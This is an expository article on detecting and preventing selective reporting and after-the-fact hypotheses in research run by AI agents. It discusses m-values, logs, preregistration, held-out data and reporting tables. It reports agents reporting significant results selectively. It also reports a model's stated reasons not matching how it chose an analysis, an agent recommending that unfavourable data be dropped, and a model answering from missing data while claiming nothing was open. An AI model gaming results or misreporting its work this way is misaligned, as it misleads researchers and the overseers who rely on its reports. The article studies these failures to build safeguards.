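If human researchers chose their analyses as the agents did, about 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. Among 897 published human estimates, 13.5% had one that low. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. The excess may also reflect differences in expertise, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why the authors chose that analysis, but it doesn't show that they chose it for its result.

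A high m-value isn't reassuring either, because a typical result can still have been reported because of its p-value. In the think-tank example, Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23, so the finding was unremarkable among the analyses that other agents had tried. Yet the agent was 2.42 times as likely to report it when it was significant.

The m-value also depends on which personas and models generate the analyses. An extra persona with extreme views would add extreme results and make a reported one look more ordinary. In the original study, switching to another model and agent software left the m-value on the same side of 0.05 for 93% of the human estimates. But the choice of model made a large difference when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found significant negative effects, and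 nine of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

The same model, GPT-6-Luna, produced p-values that bunched below 0.05 when the researchers asked it for a compelling finding. Evidently, a model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another, so an auditor should replay an agent with the exact instructions from the study.

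### What logs can't settle

Missing or altered records limit what an audit can establish. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had complete working directories but full transcripts of the agents' actions for only some of the agent software. Agents also didn't save every calculation, so a missing file is weak evidence of concealment. Plain text logs and their dates are easy to change, so a tidy log held only by the authors is weaker evidence than a copy that someone else has held since the study.

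A complete log of one session can also leave out other sessions. Suppose the sleep-app authors ran their agent five times and kept the run with the best result. If the app did nothing and all 100 analyses across the five runs were independent, the chance of finding at least one p-value of 0.02 or less would be 87%, compared with 33% for a single session. The log of the chosen session would not show the other four. The model provider's usage records are a partial check, because they cover every session on an account. For example, Chen and colleagues counted 1,625 model calls in their project, and an auditor could compare such a total with the bill.

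A model may also have learned about a dataset in training. It could then write down a correct prediction before opening the file, and the hypothesis would look prespecified in the log even though published results had informed it. This risk is greater with famous data such as Card and Krueger's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never changed its analysis of those data, possibly because it had learned in training how economists usually analyse them.

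Gunsilius and colleagues removed identifying details from the three economics studies with a made-up treatment, renamed the variables and changed the years. They then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found no matches. Renaming probably helps, as it did in Zhang and Li's gene experiment, but a model can still use what it knows without naming the source. If the results were public before the model's training ended, an auditor should call a prediction about them undetermined unless there is evidence that the model didn't know them.

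An agent's stated reasons may not be why it made a choice. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that the reasoning a language model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. In the think-tank example, GPT-6-Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". An auditor who read only that remark would have missed that the model later picked the unemployment measure because it had "the clearest negative estimate".

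An agent's reason for a choice can also be respectable and still depend on the result. In the study by Miao and colleagues, two agents obtained nearly the same negative estimates. The one with the anti-immigration persona took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed them to differences between countries and decided to adjust for those differences. Many economists would approve of that adjustment, and someone who read only the second agent's log would see nothing wrong. Stated reasons can help an auditor find when an agent made a choice, but the auditor should classify the choice by which results the agent had already seen.

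## Fixing hypotheses in advance and reporting what changed

The person running a study can establish the order of events from the start, whereas an auditor has to work it out afterwards. This takes a dated plan that the agent can't edit, data that it can't see until the plan is final, and a count of everything the agent runs. The finished report has to show where the work departed from the plan.

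### The plan

A plan should name the hypothesis, the outcome, the test and the stopping rule, which sets when data collection and analysis end. It should also state who will be excluded and what result would count as support. The plan for the sleep app could be as short as this.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Adults who use the app will remember more words than adults who don't |
| Outcome | Words recalled from a list of 30, one day after hearing it |
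| Test | Two-sided t-test, threshold 0.05 |
| Exclusions | Anyone who misses the memory test |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after 240 people have finished |
| Verdict | Supported if p < 0.05 and the app group recalls more words; otherwise not supported |

Alizadeh and colleagues found that an agent's verdicts changed far more than its estimates, and the last row guards against this problem. Their agent often ignored the rule in its own plan, so a script should apply the rule. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems that play a game and run a simulated conveyor, gives an example of a rule that a script can apply. A new system failed if the lower bound of its improvement was zero or less. Strong success required two further numerical conditions, and every other outcome was a partial success, so nobody had to interpret the results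 afterwards. The researchers also tested each analysis script on positive and negative controls before running it on the results. Anyone who finds a bug at that point can fix it without knowing which result the fix will favour.

The agent should have permission to read the plan but not to change it. The author can also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. Someone else needs a copy of the hash, because an author who holds the only copy can edit the plan and compute a new one, so the hash doesn't prove when the plan was written. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) recorded the hash of its plan and registered the plan on OSF, a public registry, with an embargo to keep it private at first.

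Software can enforce a fixed plan during the study. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, had a program check before each stage that the plan and code were unchanged, and stop if they weren't. He published the plan and code on GitHub, which logs the time of each upload. He concedes that this is weaker than a registry nobody can edit, because the program can't rule out that someone rewrote the history or kept a parallel copy.

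Plans sometimes have to change, so it helps to decide beforehand how a change will affect the claims. *What Does a Harness Repair?* had a strict rule that any recorded deviation made every claim "descriptive only". When the fourth study deviated from its plan, the researchers applied the rule and gave no verdicts. A milder rule would downgrade only the claims that the change could affect, but then someone who has already seen the results has to judge which claims those are.

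### Held-out data and a limit on runs

An author who wants the agent to explore can reserve some data for a final test.

1. Before the agent starts, split the participants at random and store one part where the agent has no access.
2. Let the agent explore the other part freely.
3. Choose one claim and register it with its test.
4. Have a script that the agent can't change run the test once on the held-out data.
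5. Report the result, whatever it is.

The data should be split by person, so that nobody's scores end up in both parts. The agent also shouldn't see averages or charts that include the held-out people.

Holding back half the data for a final test reduces power. With 240 people in two equal groups, the sleep-app study has 80% power to detect an improvement of about 0.36 standard deviations. A final test on a held-out half has only about 50% power to detect the same improvement. That half might include 30 women over 50, and a test on this subgroup would detect even an improvement of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. For a study this small, recruiting new people for the second test is better.

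Held-out data can serve as an independent test only once. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system that writes personalized content, does not allow tuning a later version on the formal test data once it has been revealed and then presenting the same data as independent confirmation. It also caps the number of changes to the system and keeps every failed attempt.

An author can apply the same limits to an agent. The program that launches the runs should number each run before it starts and keep the number even if the run crashes or the agent abandons it. The count should continue across sessions. The author has to set this up because a series of prompts to an AI assistant leaves no auditable record by default, as *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out.

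If the author already knows exactly which analysis to run, a simpler option is to specify all of it in the first prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues note that this removes the agent's own selection but gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

### Why cheap studies weaken preregistration

Preregistration works best when a study is slow and expensive. If an agent can finish one in minutes, an author can run it first, see that it succeeds and then register the plan. An author can also register 20 plans and report only the one that worked. Each plan's registration date would be genuine, but the one success would be no stronger evidence than the best result from 20 unplanned analyses.

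*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for preregistering studies that use language models in place of human participants. The economist John Horton and colleagues had questioned preregistration for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, writing that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because an author can try many versions of an experiment without anyone knowing.

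Her simulation supports her argument. She tested whether models show anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A sceptic can easily rerun the published version, but it would probably give the same result again, since the author may have picked it because it gave that result.

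Vaccaro proposes that authors disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried before registering. She would also let them register a plan in stages if they write the rules for each change beforehand. For example, a rule could be to use harder questions in the main study if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Disclosure depends on authors' honesty, as she acknowledges, but other remedies depend on it less.

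| Remedy | Does it stop an author from running the study first? | Does it stop an author from registering many plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Use data that nobody has collected yet | Yes | No |
| Have a third party hold the data | Yes, if the author has no other copy | Yes, if the holder accepts only one plan |
| Submit a registered report | Only if the data don't exist yet | Mostly, since each plan has to pass review |
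| Make every registered plan public | No | No, but readers can count the plans |

A third party could hold the real data and give the agent a description of it, along with a made-up file with the same columns. The agent would write its script using the made-up file, and the third party would run the script once on the real data and return the output.

*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes registered reports, in which authors submit their plan to a journal and run the experiment only after provisional acceptance. This reduces the temptation to hide a null result. But the journal can't tell whether authors have already run a quick simulation in private, so registered reports work best with data that nobody has collected yet.

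For the sleep app, the practical choice is to register one plan and then recruit new participants, because no agent can produce their memory scores in advance.

### Preregistering for the Next LLM

Some studies use a language model as a measuring instrument. A researcher might have a model read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less after a treatment. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can reword it until one appears. The researcher doesn't have to wait for new data, because the diaries already exist and the model is always available.

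In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose waiting for a future model instead.

1. Develop the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on the first one and report the result.

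An author can't tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, and a prompt that pushes one model towards the desired answer often fails to push the next one. The rule for which models are eligible must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise, the author could reject a model after seeing its results.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, so people presumably wrote them all. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs. There was no treatment between the days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as a false finding if a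 model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, repeated on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| False findings as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the method would have blocked about 73% of false findings in each task. The last row, calculated from their published results, helps to interpret that figure. In the diary task, a prompt that had produced a false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model (27% compared with 24%), so waiting removed nearly all the advantage of choosing it. In the review task, such a prompt was still about twice as likely as the average to produce a false finding on the next model, so some of the bias carried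 over.

The remaining false-positive rate of 27% would be far too high in a real study, but it is largely due to the low threshold. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%, and only two of the 44 false findings in the diary task reached that. An author using this method should therefore also register a significance test.

The researchers also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of seven prompt-and-settings combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, one did so again on Grok 4.20. This agrees with the earlier results, but seven cases is a small sample.

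The method did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect than measuring again with the same model. Someone who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of only about ten days. Using a newer model without registering first would not be enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false finding with at least one combination.

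Both tasks had only two possible answers, so the method may work differently for more complex measurements. An author could also register many prompts privately and report only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF eventually makes plans public.

The method also can't correct for searching through the data. If an agent finds by chance that women over 50 scored well on a word test, a new model will find the same pattern in the same scores. The method could help the sleep-app study only if a language model had graded the memory tests, for instance by judging how well people retold a story. Even then, it would guard against tuning the grading prompt but not against searching 20 outcomes and subgroups.

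### A format for reporting the analyses

After the analysis, the report needs a table that covers every planned analysis and every unplanned one. The sleep-app version could look like this.

| Analysis | Status | Result | Where the report covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in all 240 adults | Planned main test | p = 0.41, not supported | Abstract and results |
| Memory in women over 50 | Unplanned, after the main test failed | p = 0.02 (0.40 after correction for 20 tests) | Results, under "Exploratory findings" |
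| 18 other outcomes and subgroups | Unplanned, after the main test failed | None below 0.05 | Appendix, with every estimate |
| Planned analyses not run | None | | |
| Total run | 20 | | |

The row for planned analyses that the authors didn't run is useful even when it contains only "None", because without it readers often can't tell whether a missing analysis was run. The blog post *Its Ariely time* (2024) compares a published paper with its preregistration and finds that several planned tests are missing. The blogger assumes that the researchers ran them and suspects that the results were unimpressive, but has no way to know.

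Authors can add a short list of alternatives they considered but never ran, with a reason for each, as *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) suggests. That study had AI agents try other defensible analyses of published papers. In one paper, the published way of choosing the sample was the only one of several variants that gave a significant result. This doesn't prove selective reporting, but a note written at the time could have explained the choice.

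Failed analyses can go in an appendix, but a failed main test belongs in the abstract. Each appendix entry should include the estimate and its uncertainty, since readers can't determine from "not significant" alone whether the study ruled out a large effect. The wording in the main text should also distinguish tests from exploratory findings.

| Part of the paper | Planned test | Exploratory finding |
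|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "We predicted that..." | Leave it out |
| Results | "The planned test supported (or did not support)..." | "In one of 19 unplanned analyses, we found..." |
| Explanation | "The theory behind our prediction is..." | "After seeing this result, we thought of a possible explanation..." |
| Conclusion | State the verdict that the plan's rule gives | "A new study would have to test this" |

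### The sleep-app abstract, rewritten

The agent's original abstract might have read as follows.

> Hormonal changes after menopause disturb the sleep on which memory depends. We therefore predicted that a sleep app would improve memory in women over 50. The app significantly improved their memory (p = 0.02), which supports a hormonal mechanism.

An abstract in the new format would give a different account of the same results.

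> We tested whether a sleep app improves memory in 240 adults. We recorded the hypothesis and one main test before opening the data. The test did not support the hypothesis. People who used the app scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.36, p = 0.41). An AI agent then ran 19 unplanned analyses. In one of them, women over 50 who used the app had better memory scores (p = 0.02, or 0.40 after correction for all 20 analyses). This finding is exploratory and could easily be due to chance. We did not measure hormones or test any mechanism. The appendix reports all 20 analyses, and we have released the plan, code and complete log.

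The confidence interval assumes two groups of equal size. Given this interval, a large benefit for adults in general is unlikely but a small one is still possible, so "the app doesn't work" would also be too strong a conclusion.

### Whether it helps to instruct the model

Asking a model for such a report may not be enough to get one. Rocchia's experiment is the closest available test, although it concerns missing data and not HARKing. He gave 100 invented logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, an agent made a narrow query and then a broader one whose results never came back, and the log ended with a question that only the broader query could answer. An honest answer would be that the data weren't available yet.

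| Added to the log | Didn't mention the missing data | Mentioned it but still answered from the old data | Answered that the data were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| A request for a form listing findings | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| A request for a form that also lists open issues | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The honesty instruction greatly reduced omissions, but in most cases the model only added a caveat and still gave the unsupported answer. A similar instruction might get a sentence about exploratory analyses into the sleep-app paper's limitations section while the abstract still claimed success. (The counts in the last column are uncertain, because a human check confirmed only 11 of 15 such verdicts by the AI judge.)

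The form for open issues did not help much. In 70 of the 100 cases, the model wrote on it that nothing was open. The form never mentioned the missing data when the answer had left it out. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had failed to return data, its answer was yes for all 110 logs he tried. A specific question such as "Which analyses did you run that this draft doesn't mention?" may therefore work better than a general request or a form, though he didn't test that on finished reports.

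He tested one model in one situation, and he had reason to hope the longer form would work because he had designed it.

Instructions seem to work better when software can check the result. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared how a conversational agent followed its instructions in two studies. Changing a rule that anyone could check from the output, such as a limit on reply length, changed the agent's behaviour. But the agent challenged participants in about 1% of its turns whether or not it was instructed to.

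Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, which describes an agent that helps Meta staff analyse A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product. When the agent wrote reports without a template, their structure varied and some tables no longer matched the evidence. The team now uses a program that rejects a report if any required section is empty or any table or figure doesn't link to the output of an analysis tool. Repeated reports became more alike. The team doesn't say how much more accurate they became, but the quality of the agent's answers dropped on a question-and-answer forum where no template applied.

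A template doesn't stop an agent from searching for favourable results, though. In some sessions, Meta's agent recommended removing days with unfavourable readings. The team now audits completed sessions for such searches and says launch decisions should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment.

For an AI-run study, the most useful check would compare the number of analyses in the report's table with the number the launcher counted. If the program launched 20 analyses and the table lists one, the software should reject the draft. The check has to require the report to include failed analyses, because a program can also enforce their removal, as OmniScientist's does.

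### What publishers require in 2026

Rules on AI-generated work mostly require authors to disclose that they used AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 65 leading computer science conferences in January 2026 and checked again in May. Of these, 35 had a disclosure policy, and 29 borrowed closely from the policies of four professional societies (AAAI, ACL, ACM and IEEE).

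The ACM's policy, which 21 of the conferences link to or quote, prohibits listing an AI tool as an author. It permits AI-generated text, tables, code and data if the paper fully discloses them, and suggests a sentence for the acknowledgements. The AAAI and IEEE require authors to disclose any use but offer little guidance on when and where. None of the four societies specifies what details a disclosure must contain, so their policies don't require a trace log, a count of analyses or the date of the hypothesis.

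The original sleep-app paper could comply by truthfully stating that an AI tool wrote the text and code, but readers would still not know that the hypothesis came after the results.

In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey of 109 computer scientists, proposing new hypotheses was one of the three tasks for which respondents thought disclosing AI use was most necessary. But when they examined 13,867 disclosure statements from EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026, most were about polishing text and editing code. Most also didn't say that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work (98% at EMNLP and 77% at ICLR).

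Compliance also varies widely. About 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP and 64% of those submitted to ICLR contained a disclosure. He and Bu, cited in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted a policy, but only 0.1% of the papers published after 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. A policy that authors can ignore without anyone noticing probably won't produce honest accounts of how hypotheses arose.

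Vaccaro recommends that conferences and journals ask whether a study was preregistered and how many configurations the authors tried. These are proposals, and publishers' rules differ, so an author should check the current instructions of the chosen journal, conference or preprint server. An author can include the plan, the table of analyses and the log even if nobody requires them.

### The case for mandatory logs

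Luo and colleagues go further and recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for research done by AI scientist systems. Their AI auditor was much more accurate with those records than with the paper alone. Because authors can't recreate the records later, a requirement would also make them keep records from the start, when doing so takes little effort.

The time reviewers would need is a serious objection to checking every log. If each log takes two hours to check, a conference with 10,000 AI-run studies would need 20,000 hours. The conference could instead require every study to submit a log but check only a random 5%, plus those where a reviewer has a specific doubt. The random checks would take 1,000 hours, and an author who submitted ten selectively reported papers would have a 40% chance of having at least one log checked at random.

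Agents could do some of the checking. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, found that two coding agents could reproduce a large share of published results from the original data and code. That saves time on checking the numbers, but it doesn't detect selective reporting, because a selectively reported result can be reproduced perfectly. Subtle prompts also nudged the agents towards favourable analyses, so editors would need to word their instructions neutrally.

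Confidentiality is harder to resolve. A log can contain patients' records, passwords, company data or ideas for the next study. If authors can remove such passages, they can also remove an inconvenient analysis. It would be better to give the full log to a trusted third party and publish a version that marks each deletion. A company that can't share its data with outsiders could at least publish the plan, the code and the launcher's count.

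Keeping logs should usually cost little, since they are mostly text and the software can save them automatically. Preparing a log for publication could take much longer than storing it, especially if someone has to search it for personal information.

A requirement is most justified for AI scientist systems, which make most of the choices themselves and can record them all. When a person used an assistant for a study, the chat history may leave out important decisions, so publishers would gain more by asking for a dated plan and a signed count of the analyses, including those the person ran in other software.
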